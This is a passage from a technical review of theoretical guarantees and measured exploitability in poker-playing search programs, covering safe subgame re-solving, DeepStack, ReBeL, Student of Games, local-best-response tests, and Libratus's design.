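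The right strategy for a subgame (the part of the game still to play) can change even when the subgame itself does not. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) describes a game in which one player sees a coin toss and can either sell the coin or play on. Selling earns $0.50 if the coin shows heads and loses $0.50 if it shows tails. If the player plays on, an opponent guesses which side came up, and the loser pays $1. The opponent should guess heads a quarter of the time. Swapping the two sale prices changes that to three quarters, although the guessing game is the same.

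### Letting the opponent opt out

Safe re-solving replaces the assumed range with a limit on what each opposing hand can earn. In a method that Burch, Johanson and Bowling published in 2014, the program stores its own range and the value of each possible opposing hand against the program's previous strategy. It then solves a modified subgame, often called a gadget game, in which the opponent receives a random hand and can either take that hand's stored value and stop, or play on.

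In the matching-pennies game, both stored values are 4/3. If the program's new strategy gave the guesser more than 4/3 in one version, the guesser would play on in that version and take the 4/3 in the other. The program therefore needs $2x \le 4/3$ and $2-x \le 4/3$. Only $x = 2/3$ satisfies both, so the search recovers the equilibrium.

The program could always repeat its old strategy, which keeps every opposing hand from earning more than its stored value. An exact solution of the modified subgame can't do worse, so no opposing hand earns more than before, and the new strategy is no more exploitable than the old one.

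This guarantee is relative to the blueprint, a strategy for the whole game computed before play. In Brown and Sandholm's blueprint for the coin game, the opponent guesses heads half the time, guesses tails a quarter of the time and otherwise forfeits $1. The player who sees the coin can win an average of $0.50 against this opponent by selling heads and playing on with tails. In the blueprint, the player plays on more often with heads, so unsafe re-solving makes the opponent always guess heads, and the player can then win an average of $0.75. Safe re-solving keeps that average at $0.50 or less.

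Safe re-solving does not necessarily find the best strategy, which would hold the player to zero on average. If the opponent never forfeits, the stored values allow any probability of guessing heads between 1/2 and 3/4. The player can win $0.25 on average if the probability is 1/2 and $0.50 if it is 3/4. The best strategy guesses heads a quarter of the time, but the stored values rule this out because a player with heads would earn more from playing on than under the blueprint. Brown and Sandholm's method, reach subgame solving, takes into account that a player with heads would rather have sold. The program Libratus used a version of their approach.

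*Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) studies how to choose among the equilibria of a gadget game. All of them are safe, but their exploitability can differ considerably, as in the coin game.

### DeepStack's continual re-solving

DeepStack has no blueprint to protect. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017), in *DeepStack*, describe a program that re-solves every time it has to act, uses the result for that one action and then throws the strategy away. Between decisions it keeps only its own range and a list of values, one for each hand the opponent may hold. It updates them as follows:

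1. After its own action, it takes the opponent's values for that action from the latest solution and updates its own range by Bayes' rule.
2. After a new public card, it takes the values for that card from the latest solution and removes impossible hands from its range.
3. After the opponent's action, it changes nothing.

The third rule works because the opponent's values need only be upper limits. Suppose a hand could earn 3 big blinds by betting and 1 by checking, and the opponent checks. DeepStack can let the hand earn up to 3 from there without becoming more exploitable, because the opponent could have earned 3 by betting. DeepStack doesn't need to interpret the size of a bet to update these values, and it re-solves from the actual pot, so it avoids the translation step that was the main weakness of Full Cards.

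Re-solving to the end of the hand is possible only late in the game. Earlier, DeepStack looks ahead to the end of the betting round and uses neural networks to estimate the values beyond that point. A hand's value depends on both players' ranges, which change with each pass of CFR, so DeepStack queries the network again on every pass. Looking ahead four actions reduces the problem from 10^160 decision points to at most 10^17, and allowing only a few bet sizes reduces it to about 10^7, which DeepStack can solve in under five seconds on one graphics card.

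### Theorem 1 and its constants

Moravčík and colleagues state their guarantee as

$$\text{exploitability} < k_1\,\varepsilon + \frac{k_2}{\sqrt{T}}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest error of the value function, $T$ is the number of CFR iterations in each re-solve, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants that depend on the game. The proof in *Supplementary Materials for DeepStack* supplies the constants. After $d$ re-solves, exploitability is at most

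$$(d+1)\frac{k}{\sqrt T} + (2d+1)\,j\,\varepsilon$$

so $k_1 = (2d+1)j$ and $k_2 = (d+1)k$. The initial solution contributes $k/\sqrt T + j\varepsilon$. Each re-solve adds at most another $k/\sqrt T$ for the unfinished search and $2j\varepsilon$ for errors in the values, both inside the search and in the limits carried over from the previous one.

The number $j$ counts the subgames at the edge of the lookahead, where the network takes over. For $k$, the proof gives

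$$k = \Delta\,|I|\,\sqrt{A}$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the largest possible win and the largest possible loss, $|I|$ is the number of decision points in the lookahead and $A$ is the largest number of actions at any of them.

With stacks of 200 big blinds, $\Delta$ is 400. A rough calculation for one of DeepStack's flop searches, with 10^7 decision points, five actions and 1,000 iterations, gives

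$$\frac{k}{\sqrt T} \approx \frac{400 \times 10^7 \times \sqrt5}{\sqrt{1000}} \approx 2.8 \times 10^8 \text{ big blinds per hand}$$

The theorem's bound exceeds 200 big blinds, the most a player can lose in a hand, so it doesn't rule out any level of exploitability. It would take about 10^20 iterations to get just one term of the bound below 0.75 big blinds per hand, which is what a player loses by always folding. If the lookahead included every legal bet, it could have 10^17 decision points, and the bound would be ten billion times larger.

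The error term is also large. In the proof, $\varepsilon$ is the sum of the network's errors over all the opponent's possible hands, of which there are 1,176 on the flop. If the network were wrong by 1 per cent of the pot on each hand, $\varepsilon$ would be about 12 pots. Before the flop, $j$ is at least 22,100, the number of possible flops, so $j\varepsilon$ would be at least about 260,000 pots.

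A program with a large bound can still be hard to exploit, because the proof assumes that the opponent always reaches the hands whose value has risen and never those whose value has fallen, and that the errors at every decision point add up instead of cancelling. For the limit program Cepheus, for example, CFR's standard bound after 1,579 passes is more than a trillion big blinds per hand, but the program's measured exploitability was just under a thousandth of a big blind per hand. Nobody can make the same comparison for DeepStack, because its exploitability in the full game is unknown.

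### Where DeepStack departs from the theorem

Moravčík and colleagues write that using only a few bet sizes in DeepStack's lookahead "voids the soundness property" of Theorem 1. DeepStack stores a limit on what each of the opponent's hands can win, computed by a search in which the opponent has only a few bets. If another bet would earn some hand more, the limit for that hand is too low, and DeepStack may not be able to keep the opponent from exceeding it. The supplement tests how much sparse betting distorts values in 100 random river situations. With 1,000 iterations, the sum of the errors was 25.5 mbb with a pot-sized bet and all-in, 64.8 with a bet of twice the pot and all-in, and 18.1 with nine bet sizes. A well-chosen pair of bets therefore adds fairly little error on the river, but this average does not limit what a best responder could win with an unusual bet.

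The theorem's bound depends on the largest error in DeepStack's value networks, but its designers measured the average error. On positions the networks had not trained on, the average loss was 0.026 of the pot for the turn and 0.034 for the flop. A best responder would steer the game towards the positions where the networks are most wrong. The averages may also overstate the problem, since a position can have several equilibria with different values, and the network may have learned the values of a different equilibrium from the one used in the test. The training values were approximate, because they came from solutions with only four actions and 1,000 iterations, and the flop network learned partly from the turn network's estimates.

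DeepStack runs 1,000 iterations before the river and 2,000 on the river, and leaves the early ones out of its averages. Before the flop, it averages only the last 20.

The theorem sets the opponent's limits at what each hand could earn with a best response to DeepStack's strategy. DeepStack instead uses what the hand earned on average against that strategy during the search, which is never more. According to the supplement, this substitution lacked a theoretical justification but generally produced less exploitable strategies in smaller games. The designers suggest that the lower limits compensate for the small amount each inexact re-solve gives away to a best responder.

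When DeepStack acts first in a new round, it solves a modified subgame in which the opponent must play on nine times in ten with a hand drawn from an estimated range. This speeds up the search, but, as in unsafe re-solving, the guarantee no longer holds if the estimate is wrong.

**Grouped hands.** When DeepStack re-solves on the turn, it merges similar river hands, as the older programs did.

Because of these departures, the evidence for DeepStack's strength has to come from tests, such as the LBR matches described in the next section. The departures don't show that DeepStack is weak.

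### ReBeL's guarantee

ReBeL, which Facebook researchers published in 2020, does not need stored limits or an option to stop. At each decision it runs $T$ iterations of CFR, picks one at random and plays that iteration's strategy. It then assumes that both players followed that strategy and starts its next search from the resulting ranges.

Playing the strategy from a random CFR iteration is safe because, on average, it matches CFR's average strategy, which is close to equilibrium. In the rock-paper-scissors variant, ReBeL can play rock for a whole game, as long as it does so in 40 per cent of games. The opponent may know the algorithm, but must not know the random draw. Brown and colleagues write that all earlier search programs for imperfect-information games used unsafe search at least in part, because the constraints of safe search made them play worse in practice.

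They prove that ReBeL plays within

$$\delta C_1 + \frac{\delta C_2}{\sqrt T}$$

of a Nash equilibrium, where $\delta$ is the largest error of the value network at the edge of any search and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants of the game. The second $\delta$ appears to be a mistake. With a perfect network, the formula would give perfect play after a single iteration, whereas the first step of the proof has an error proportional to $1/\sqrt T$ even without a network. The proof supports a bound of the form $\delta C_1 + C_2/\sqrt T$.

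The theorem on ReBeL's training assumes an idealized value function that stores the latest result for every combination of public state and ranges, and returns zero for any combination it hasn't seen. It also assumes that training continues until these values converge. The possible ranges form a continuum, so a real network has to generalize, and the theorem doesn't bound the resulting error.

ReBeL's hold'em program also considered at most nine actions at a time, and it searched with a modified form of CFR-AVG that Brown and colleagues had not proved sound. They compared the proven and modified forms in a game that starts on the turn, with exact values at the edge of the search. The proven form did worse than the modified one, which converged with every set of bets, stacks and ranges that they tested. Whether it converges in general was still an open question when they published.

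### Student of Games and a better measure of error

Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues (2021), in *Student of Games*, describe a single algorithm for chess, Go, poker and the board game Scotland Yard. It re-solves with an opt-out, as DeepStack does, but adds positions to its search tree as it goes. Its exploitability is at most

$$(5D+2)\left(F\varepsilon + NU\sqrt{\frac{A}{T}}\right)$$

where $D$ is the number of re-solves, $F$ the largest number of positions at the edge of the tree, $N$ a limit on the number of decision points inside it, and $U$ the largest difference in value between two strategies at any decision point. $A$ and $T$ are as before. The theorem requires that the search never remove a position from the tree, because repeated removal could prevent the errors from shrinking.

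$\varepsilon$ is a looser measure of error here than in DeepStack's theorem. Suppose a player in matching pennies chooses heads with probability 0.501. The opponent's only exact best response is to guess heads every time, which gives the player's heads a value of −1 and tails a value of 1. If the probability falls to 0.499, the two values swap. A network that returns zero for both is wrong by a total of 2 on DeepStack's measure, but zero is exactly the value of each against an opponent who guesses at random, and guessing at random earns the opponent only 0.002 less than the best response.

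The jump also makes DeepStack's condition impossible to meet in such a position. A neural network's output changes continuously with its input, so it can't match a sudden swap from (−1, 1) to (1, −1). Somewhere near the jump its total error must be about 2 or more, in a game where no player can lose more than 1. Schmid and colleagues require only that the network's values lie close to those of some nearly optimal strategy. They also prove a bound for limits taken from the search's own averages. DeepStack had used such limits without a proof.

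The theorem still does not cover their poker program. In each hand the program considers a single bet size, drawn at random between half the pot and the whole pot, so the guarantee covers a much smaller game than hold'em. It runs about 1,000 passes of regret updates for each decision. It also mixes the opponent's earlier range into each new search in equal parts, much like DeepStack's forced range.

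### What the theorems establish

With exact values and unlimited iterations, continual re-solving, ReBeL's search with a randomly chosen iteration, and the Student of Games search all reach an equilibrium. Unsafe re-solving doesn't, and in the matching-pennies game it can concede 5/3 however long it runs. Older programs based on abstraction have no such guarantee. The guarantees for the first three methods hold whatever the opponent does and don't require a correct guess about the opponent's range. Errors grow only in proportion to the number of re-solves, even in a long hand.

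The theorems are therefore better evidence that the design of these programs is sound than that any particular program plays well. They justify spending more computation on search or training a better network, but they don't establish how much is enough.

Neither a tighter bound for a game the size of hold'em nor a counterexample to these theorems seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) restates the guarantee for gadget games, that the new strategy is no more exploitable than the blueprint, and illustrates it with another version of matching pennies. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* relies on the same guarantee. If the blueprint loses 3,000 mbb/h to a best responder, a safe search could still lose as much. *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (2026) concerns games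 with more than two players, which the theorems for DeepStack, ReBeL and Student of Games do not cover.

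## Best-response tests of DeepStack, ReBeL and later search programs

Lisý and Bowling, who designed LBR, also worked on DeepStack, and the DeepStack team tested their program against LBR before publishing it in early 2017. LBR lost in all four settings they reported. LBR also lost to ReBeL, Student of Games and a program called Supremus, in the one setting published for each. These results show that the search programs avoid the worst errors of the competition programs, but they don't establish how exploitable any of the search programs is.

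### Four settings against DeepStack

A single DeepStack search gives LBR the strategy it needs, because the search covers every hand DeepStack could hold. Moravčík and colleagues describe the resulting strategy as static. DeepStack chooses its actions at random, but it computes their probabilities deterministically, so LBR can look them up in advance.

But each look-up requires a new search. To compare 56 bets, LBR needs up to 56 searches of up to five seconds each, so one decision can take nearly five minutes. This probably explains why at least one of the DeepStack tests covered only 10,000 hands, compared with 100,000 for each competition program.

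The table gives LBR's winnings in mbb/h, from *Supplementary Materials for DeepStack*. A negative figure means the program won. Outside the rounds named in each heading, LBR only called or checked, except that in the flop test it could also fold on the turn and river.

| Program | Fold and call, all rounds | Fold, call, pot, all-in, turn and river | 56 bets, turn and river | 56 bets, flop only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
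| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 ± 56 | 3,852 ± 141 | 4,675 ± 152 | 983 ± 95 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 ± 50 | 4,020 ± 115 | 3,763 ± 104 | 1,227 ± 79 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 ± 47 | 2,597 ± 140 | 3,302 ± 122 | 847 ± 78 |
| Full Cards (100 big blinds) | −424 ± 37 | −536 ± 87 | 2,403 ± 87 | 1,008 ± 68 |
| DeepStack | −428 ± 87 | −383 ± 219 | −775 ± 255 | −602 ± 214 |

When LBR is limited to folding and calling, it can profit only from the program's own betting. It folds its weaker hands if the program bluffs too rarely and calls if the program bluffs too often. The test does not show how the program defends against raises, because it never faces one.

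The setting with pot and all-in bets on the last two rounds exposed weaknesses in the older programs' card abstraction. DeepStack also groups river hands when it searches on the turn, so this setting tests that shortcut too.

The setting with 56 bets on the last two rounds adds bet sizes that a program is unlikely to have considered in advance. Full Cards translated them badly, but DeepStack doesn't use translation and won 775 mbb/h, its largest win in the table.

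Full Cards did about as well as DeepStack or better in the two settings without unusual bet sizes. In the two settings with 56 bet sizes, DeepStack did better by about 3,200 mbb/h on the last two rounds and 1,600 on the flop. These gaps are approximate because the two programs had different stack sizes. Without the 56-bet settings, the table would not distinguish DeepStack from Full Cards, which is exploitable for more than 2,400 mbb/h.

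### The flop test and the neural networks

The flop-only setting targets DeepStack's neural networks, because on the flop DeepStack relies on its turn network for the value of every possible pair of private cards. From the turn onwards, its search reaches the end of the hand.

*Analysis and Optimization of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks* (2018) warns that wrong predictions by such a network could make the resulting strategy highly exploitable. One possible cause of such errors is that DeepStack sorts the possible hands in a range into 1,000 groups and gives its network only the probability of each group, so the network can't tell apart two hands in the same group.

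LBR lost 602 mbb/h to DeepStack when it could make any of the 56 bets on the flop and only fold or call afterwards. LBR should have profited if network errors had made DeepStack fold far too often to flop bets or call with far too many weak hands.

The test is less suited to finding subtler errors. The turn network estimates how much each hand will win or lose over the remaining betting, while LBR chooses its actions as if there were no more betting. Suppose the network overvalues a hand by 2 big blinds because it misjudges the river play. An opponent who planned ahead could steer the game towards positions where DeepStack holds that hand and win the difference on the river. LBR doesn't plan for the river, so it could do this only by luck.

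The four settings also did not let LBR raise before the flop. It could fold or call there in the fold-and-call setting, and it always called in the other three. DeepStack's pre-flop search depends on the flop network, which was trained partly on the turn network's estimates, so errors in either network can affect it. Lisý and Bowling tested the competition programs with all 56 bets available from the first round, but the DeepStack table does not include that setting.

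### Changing DeepStack's own bets

DeepStack's designers also tested whether its short list of bets made it easier to exploit. They varied the bets it could consider for its next action, and each version played 10,000 hands against the LBR setting that had come closest to a profit. In that setting, LBR could bet the pot or go all-in on the turn and river.

| Bets DeepStack could consider | LBR's result (mbb/h) |
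|---|---|
| Pot, all-in | −479 ± 216 |
| Standard list (varies by round) | −383 ± 219 |
| Half, one, one and a half and two times the pot, all-in | −406 ± 218 |

The largest difference between the versions is 96 mbb/h, with a margin of error of about 300, so the test can't rank them. The supplement concludes only that DeepStack can be hard to exploit with a small number of bets. LBR could use only two bet sizes in these matches, so the evidence on unusual bets comes only from the 56-bet settings.

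The summary table in the main DeepStack article lists a local best response (LBR) bound of 0 for DeepStack and 4,020 for Slumbot. A footnote explains that LBR found no positive lower bound for DeepStack, so the 0 is not an estimate of its exploitability. Moravčík and colleagues leave open whether DeepStack is much less exploitable than the older programs or LBR doesn't look far enough ahead. *Supplementary Materials for DeepStack* cautions that the experiments "do not prove that DeepStack is flawless". Moravčík and colleagues think that finding its flaws would take a more sophisticated search than the one that beat the older programs.

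### Later programs against LBR

Designers of later search programs used two of the four settings.

| Program | LBR's actions | LBR's result (mbb/h) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepStack | Fold and call, all rounds | −428 ± 87 |
| DeepStack, rebuilt in 2020 | Fold and call, all rounds | −536 ± 68 |
| Supremus | Fold and call, all rounds | −951 ± 96 |
| Student of Games | Fold and call, all rounds | −434 ± 9 |
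| DeepStack | Fold, call, pot, all-in, turn and river | −383 ± 219 |
| ReBeL | Fold, call, pot, all-in, turn and river | −881 ± 94 |

**Supremus and the rebuilt DeepStack.** In *Unlocking the Potential of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks* (2020), Zarick, Pellegrino and colleagues first rebuilt DeepStack from its published description. On test positions, their turn network had an error of 0.016 of the pot, compared with 0.026 for the original, and their flop network had an error of 0.028, compared with 0.034. The original paper did not explain how DeepStack grouped river hands, so they used a river network instead. They also used the record of DeepStack's matches against professionals to check that the two programs opened the betting with similar hands. The rebuilt program is therefore close to DeepStack but not identical.

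The rebuilt program beat LBR by 536 mbb/h and lost to Slumbot by 63 ± 40 mbb/h over 150,000 hands. Zarick and colleagues call this a considerable margin, but their ± is one standard error, so the loss is only about 1.6 standard errors from zero and could be due to chance. The match still shows that a comfortable win over LBR doesn't guarantee a win over an older kind of program. LBR had won 522 mbb/h from the 2016 version of Slumbot in the same fold-and-call setting.

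Supremus improves on this design with a faster variant of CFR, more iterations per search, more training data and a value network at the end of every round except the last. Its designers report that it has a lower exploitability than DeepStack against LBR, based on LBR losing 951 mbb/h to Supremus and 428 mbb/h to DeepStack. LBR's larger loss does not establish that Supremus is less exploitable.

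**Student of Games**, first published as Player of Games, beat LBR by 434 mbb/h, according to Schmid and colleagues, who do not give the number of hands. Full Cards had almost the same result, and its main weakness appeared only when LBR could use unfamiliar bets.

Student of Games considers only one bet size per hand in its own search. Schmid and colleagues cite DeepStack's LBR results as a sign that such a short list gives opponents no easy exploit, as long as the program takes into account the full size of the opponent's bets. But DeepStack beat a version of LBR that could choose from 56 bets, while the reported tests of Student of Games used a version that never bet.

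Brown and colleagues ran LBR against ReBeL with a pot-sized bet and all-in on the last two rounds, and LBR lost 881 mbb/h. They don't give the number of hands, but their stated uncertainty would correspond to about 14,000 if the results varied as much from hand to hand as DeepStack's did.

When an opponent makes a bet that is not on ReBeL's list, the program adds the bet to its search. This should protect it from the translation errors of Full Cards, but LBR hardly tests this protection, because its pot-sized and all-in bets are standard choices that ReBeL's list probably includes.

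### Exact exploitability in smaller games

ReBeL and Student of Games have exact exploitability results in games small enough to compute a full best response, while LBR matches can't provide exact results. Their papers also show how to measure the exploitability of a program whose strategy changes from one search to the next.

Brown and colleagues used a reduced game called turn endgame hold'em. Both players automatically check or call for the first two rounds, each has $1,000 in the pot when the turn begins, and they then play the last two rounds with at most three raise sizes. The game has about 2 × 10^11 decision points, not counting the varied stacks and bet sizes used in training. The researchers trained ReBeL on many sets of public cards and measured its exploitability on one set (three of spades, seven of hearts, ten of diamonds and king of spades), with $20,000 stacks.

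ReBeL was about as exploitable as a strategy from 125 passes of CFR over the whole reduced game. Brown and colleagues plotted the underlying values as a curve and gave no figure in mbb/h. They note that top poker programs typically use between 100 and 1,000 passes. Those programs usually ran CFR on games with grouped cards, however, so the comparison is useful for judging how well the solving converged but not much use for judging how exploitable the programs were in full hold'em.

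The same experiment showed how much the training positions matter. DeepStack's designers trained its networks on random poker situations, generated with rules that made them more realistic. When Brown and colleagues trained a network on uniformly random ranges without such rules, it learned nothing useful. The low exploitability came from ReBeL's own network, which was trained on positions from self-play.

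Unlike LBR, the best responder in this test could plan through the turn and river. But it could use only the bet sizes in the reduced game, and ReBeL's search started on the turn, so the result doesn't cover other bet sizes or errors on the first two rounds.

Brown and colleagues also tested ReBeL in Liar's Dice, in which players roll dice in secret and take turns making higher claims about all the dice until one challenges the other. The table compares ReBeL with CFR run on the whole game. Both used 1,024 iterations, but ReBeL ran them in each search and looked only two actions ahead. The values are exploitabilities in the game's own units, averaged over the two seats.

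| Method | One die each, five faces | One die each, six faces | Two dice each, three faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFR on the whole game | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| ReBeL | 0.015 | 0.024 | 0.017 |

ReBeL was roughly ten times as exploitable as CFR run on the whole game. Programs use search because that becomes impractical as the game grows.

The ReBeL figures are upper bounds. ReBeL's real strategy is an average over all the iterations it might draw, which Brown and colleagues estimated from 1,024 playthroughs. A small sample makes a balanced strategy look uneven. Someone who chooses rock, paper or scissors with equal probability might pick rock five times in ten games, and a best response to that sample would appear to have an advantage that doesn't exist.

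Schmid and colleagues faced a similar problem with Student of Games in Leduc hold'em. The result of one search can depend on earlier searches, so the program doesn't have a single strategy to look up. They ran the search at every public state, starting from the beginning of the game so that each search followed from the ones before it, and combined the results into one complete strategy. They repeated this with 50 random seeds and computed the lowest, average and highest exploitability.

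Exploitability fell quickly as the network trained and fell further with more simulations per search. This matches the convergence theorem, which predicts that better values and more search both lower exploitability. Standard reinforcement learning methods did much worse in Leduc. Schmid and colleagues' best policy-gradient program was exploitable for 78 mbb/h, and two methods that learn the value of each action were exploitable for about 900 and 1,300. A tree search that guessed the hidden cards was exploitable for at least 465 mbb/h at every setting they tried.

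Those figures are in thousandths of a chip, for a game played with a six-card deck. They can't be converted into an estimate of Student of Games' exploitability in no-limit hold'em, where the network has to cover far more positions.

### Modicum and AlphaHoldem

Some strong programs, such as Modicum, have no LBR result in these comparisons. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) describes a search method that needs no network to estimate the value of every hand for every pair of ranges. Modicum, built with this method, beat two earlier top programs while running on an ordinary four-core processor with 16 gigabytes of memory.

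When its search reaches the depth limit, Modicum lets the opponent choose among several strategies for the rest of the hand. Each one gives the positions at the limit different values, so Modicum has to find a strategy that does well against all the opponent's choices.

The version of rock-paper-scissors in which scissors doubles the stakes shows why this helps. Suppose the first player searches only their own move and uses equilibrium values for what follows. Every move is then worth zero, and the search has no reason to prefer 40 per cent rock, 40 per cent paper and 20 per cent scissors to any other mixture. If the opponent can instead choose rock, paper or scissors at the limit, the first player's average results against these replies are

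$$p-2s,\qquad 2s-r,\qquad 2r-2p$$

where $r$, $p$ and $s$ are the probabilities of the three moves. Only the equilibrium mixture keeps all three from falling below zero.

The method's result depends on which choices it gives the opponent. If the search leaves out scissors as a reply, it computes that the best strategy is to play paper 80 per cent of the time and scissors 20 per cent, for an expected win of 0.4 points per game. An opponent who always plays scissors would instead win an average of 1.6 points per game against that strategy. Hold'em has far too many possible continuations to list, and a best responder could use one that the search left out.

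Nobody seems to have measured how large this weakness is in Modicum. Its LBR entry is blank in the comparisons by Brown and colleagues (2020) and by Schmid and colleagues.

Unlike DeepStack and ReBeL, AlphaHoldem, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2022, doesn't search during play. Its neural network takes in the cards and the betting history and returns an action. *AlphaExploitem*, the 2026 paper on learning to exploit weak opponents, builds on this design and describes AlphaHoldem as reaching the level of CFR programs with a fraction of the computing power.

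That description is about playing strength and is compatible with a wide range of exploitability, since the competition programs that lost thousands of mbb/h to LBR also used CFR. It is unclear whether anyone has run an exploiter against AlphaHoldem in the full game. Such a test should be much easier than one on DeepStack, because an exploiter could get AlphaHoldem's action probabilities from its network without running a new search.

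### Running stronger exploiters against search programs

ISMCTS-BR and CDBR could look for the errors that LBR misses, but their designers ran them in full no-limit hold'em against Slumbot, which doesn't search. LBR is the only exploiter listed in the comparisons of search programs by Brown et al. and Schmid et al.

The amount of computation required is a large obstacle. CDBR needs the program's strategy at every decision in its lookahead, after every combination of bets and raises. DeepStack has to run a separate search for each of these decisions, starting from the range and the limits on the opponent's hands that the previous search produced.

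Suppose an exploiter considers three bets, DeepStack could answer each with any of three raises, and the exploiter could answer each raise with either of two re-raises. Computing DeepStack's replies takes 3 searches for the bets and 18 for the re-raises, or 21 in all. At five seconds each, they take 105 seconds for one decision by the exploiter, not counting the time to solve the exploiter's own side. Looking further ahead or including a new card multiplies the number of searches.

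ReBeL is harder to test because an exploiter's winnings are a valid lower bound on its exploitability only if the exploiter doesn't know which search iteration ReBeL has randomly drawn. A fair test has to average ReBeL's strategy over the possible draws, which requires more computation for every decision.

### Comparing results across programs

The LBR results in the table of later programs come from different settings, so they can't be used to rank the programs. ReBeL's 881 mbb/h and Supremus's 951 are close, but LBR could bet on the turn and river against ReBeL and could never bet against Supremus. DeepStack's results range from 383 to 775 across its four settings, a wider spread than the gap between several of the programs in any one setting.

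The papers also report uncertainty differently. Brown and colleagues list DeepStack's −383 ± 219 as a win of 383 ± 112, which converts a 95 per cent interval to one standard error. Zarick and colleagues and Schmid and colleagues say that their own figures show one standard error, but both copy DeepStack's ± 87 unchanged. If that is also a 95 per cent interval, the standard error is about 44. Schmid and colleagues also label the ± on their own match against Slumbot inconsistently, as a 95 per cent interval in the text and a standard error in the table caption.

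A program that wins more against LBR in the same setting isn't necessarily less exploitable. ReBeL won about 500 mbb/h more than DeepStack, with a standard error of about 146, so the difference is probably real. But LBR calls every bet on the first two rounds in that setting, so ReBeL may have won more only because it bets more heavily in those rounds.

The neural-network program from *The Advantage Regret-Matching Actor-Critic* is a more extreme case. Schmid and colleagues list its loss to a version of LBR that only folds and calls as 460 ± 260 mbb/h, ten times the 46 in the original paper. This supports the suspicion that the original figures were in chips. If they were, LBR's largest loss to the network was almost ten times its loss to ReBeL in a nearly identical setting. Yet an opponent who never bets could probably win several hundred mbb/h from the network, although the uncertainty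 on that result is large.

DeepStack and ReBeL beat LBR when it could bet the pot or go all-in on the turn and river, so they lack the large errors that LBR, looking one action ahead, found with those bets in every competition program. DeepStack also avoided large, simple errors in its replies to unusual bets on the flop, turn and river.

The fold-and-call results for Supremus and Student of Games show only that their betting isn't so unbalanced that an opponent could profit by choosing when to fold. These results don't test how the programs respond to raises. The LBR results set no upper limit on any program's exploitability, so an opponent who plans ahead might still win several hundred or even several thousand mbb/h.

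## Libratus and Pluribus: what has and has not been measured

Libratus beat four heads-up specialists in January 2017, and Pluribus beat professionals at six-player tables in a match published in 2019. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University built both programs. Their main articles give no exploitability figure for either program in full-size poker, but Brown and Sandholm measured the exact exploitability of Libratus's search methods in smaller games. In one, a program that rounded an unfamiliar bet to a familiar size was exploitable for 1,465 mbb/h, and one that re-solved for the actual bet was exploitable for 119.

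### How Libratus plays

*Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) describes the three parts of Libratus: a blueprint strategy, a search that takes over from the turn onward, and a module that added to the blueprint overnight.

The blueprint keeps every hand separate before and on the flop. On the turn it merges 55 million combinations of cards into 2.5 million groups, and on the river it merges 2.4 billion into 1.25 million, or about 1,900 combinations per group. Most of its bet sizes are the ones that earlier competition programs used most often. Brown and Sandholm solved this smaller game with a form of CFR that samples hands and usually skips actions that have done very badly. Skipping these actions made the calculation about three times faster, so they could solve a more detailed game.

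Libratus uses the blueprint's strategy for the turn and river only to estimate what each opposing hand is worth. When play reaches the turn, it solves the rest of the game with every private hand kept separate. It solves again each time the opponent bets, using the actual size of the bet. The new solution is meant to limit each opposing hand to what its best listed action could have earned, so that the opponent gains nothing by choosing an unlisted bet.

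Brown and colleagues explain in their 2018 paper on depth-limited search that solving subgames in real time took too much computation before the turn. Libratus therefore plays the blueprint in the first two betting rounds and maps unfamiliar bets to a listed size, unless an all-in bet has already ended the betting. The remaining abstraction errors depend on the stage of the hand.

| Stage | How Libratus chooses its action | Error it inherits from the blueprint |
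|---|---|---|
| Pre-flop and flop | Looks it up in the blueprint | Rounds bets that the blueprint lacks |
| Start of the turn | One unsafe search, all hands separate | Assumes that the blueprint's ranges are right |
| After each later bet | Safe search, all hands separate | Uses the blueprint's estimates as limits |

Libratus thus removes the two errors that hurt the older competition programs most on the last two rounds, grouping cards and rounding bets. Both can still affect it indirectly. If an opponent bets an unlisted size on the flop, the blueprint has no probabilities for it, so the ranges at the start of the turn presumably come from the nearby size that Libratus substituted.

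Post-processing, which adjusts a program's action probabilities, also affects worst-case loss. A cruder version that drops rare actions on the last two rounds improved the Libratus blueprint's result against Baby Tartanian8 from −8 ± 15 to 18 ± 21 mbb/h, but Brown and Sandholm note that, like purification, it makes a program more exploitable. The full program used post-processing only on the first two rounds, in a version they describe as more robust.

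Libratus also raises or lowers all its bet sizes by up to 8 per cent from one hand to the next, starting at the first search. This makes its habits harder for a person to learn, but gives little protection against a best responder, who knows how the program picks the sizes and can work out a reply to each.

### Repairs between sessions

During the 20-day match, Libratus recorded the bet sizes that the four professionals used most in the first betting round. Each night it chose up to three, favouring sizes that were common and far from those already in the blueprint. It then computed a response to each and added the responses that had converged reasonably well by morning to the blueprint.

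Some of these calculations assumed that the opponent would make only the new bet at that point, which is risky if the opponent has other options. Libratus used the resulting strategies only against an opponent who chose that size most of the time. The other calculations also allowed a standard bet.

The Gradient's *Libratus*, a 2018 explainer, concludes that the program became harder to exploit during the match. That is plausible for the bet sizes it added, but Brown and Sandholm did not measure whether this happened. The professionals' bets are also an imperfect guide to the worst case, since the most damaging size may be one that none of them tried.

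### Estimated values instead of a strict guarantee

The original form of safe re-solving uses the blueprint to limit how much each opposing hand can win, so it may barely improve on a weak blueprint. Libratus instead sets these limits from estimates of what each hand would win if both sides played well.

Such estimates can be accurate even when the blueprint's strategy is exploitable. Brown and Sandholm solved a version of hold'em that ends after the flop and found that the player in the better seat wins 37 mbb/h when both sides play perfectly. An abstraction 0.02 per cent the size of that game gave an estimate of 35 mbb/h, although a best responder could beat its strategies for the two seats by 112 and 21 mbb/h.

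The price is that the new strategy may be more exploitable than the blueprint. Brown and Sandholm prove a different bound, for a form of safe search that makes the smallest improvement across all opposing hands as large as possible:

$$\varepsilon(\sigma') \le \varepsilon(\sigma^*) + 2\Delta$$

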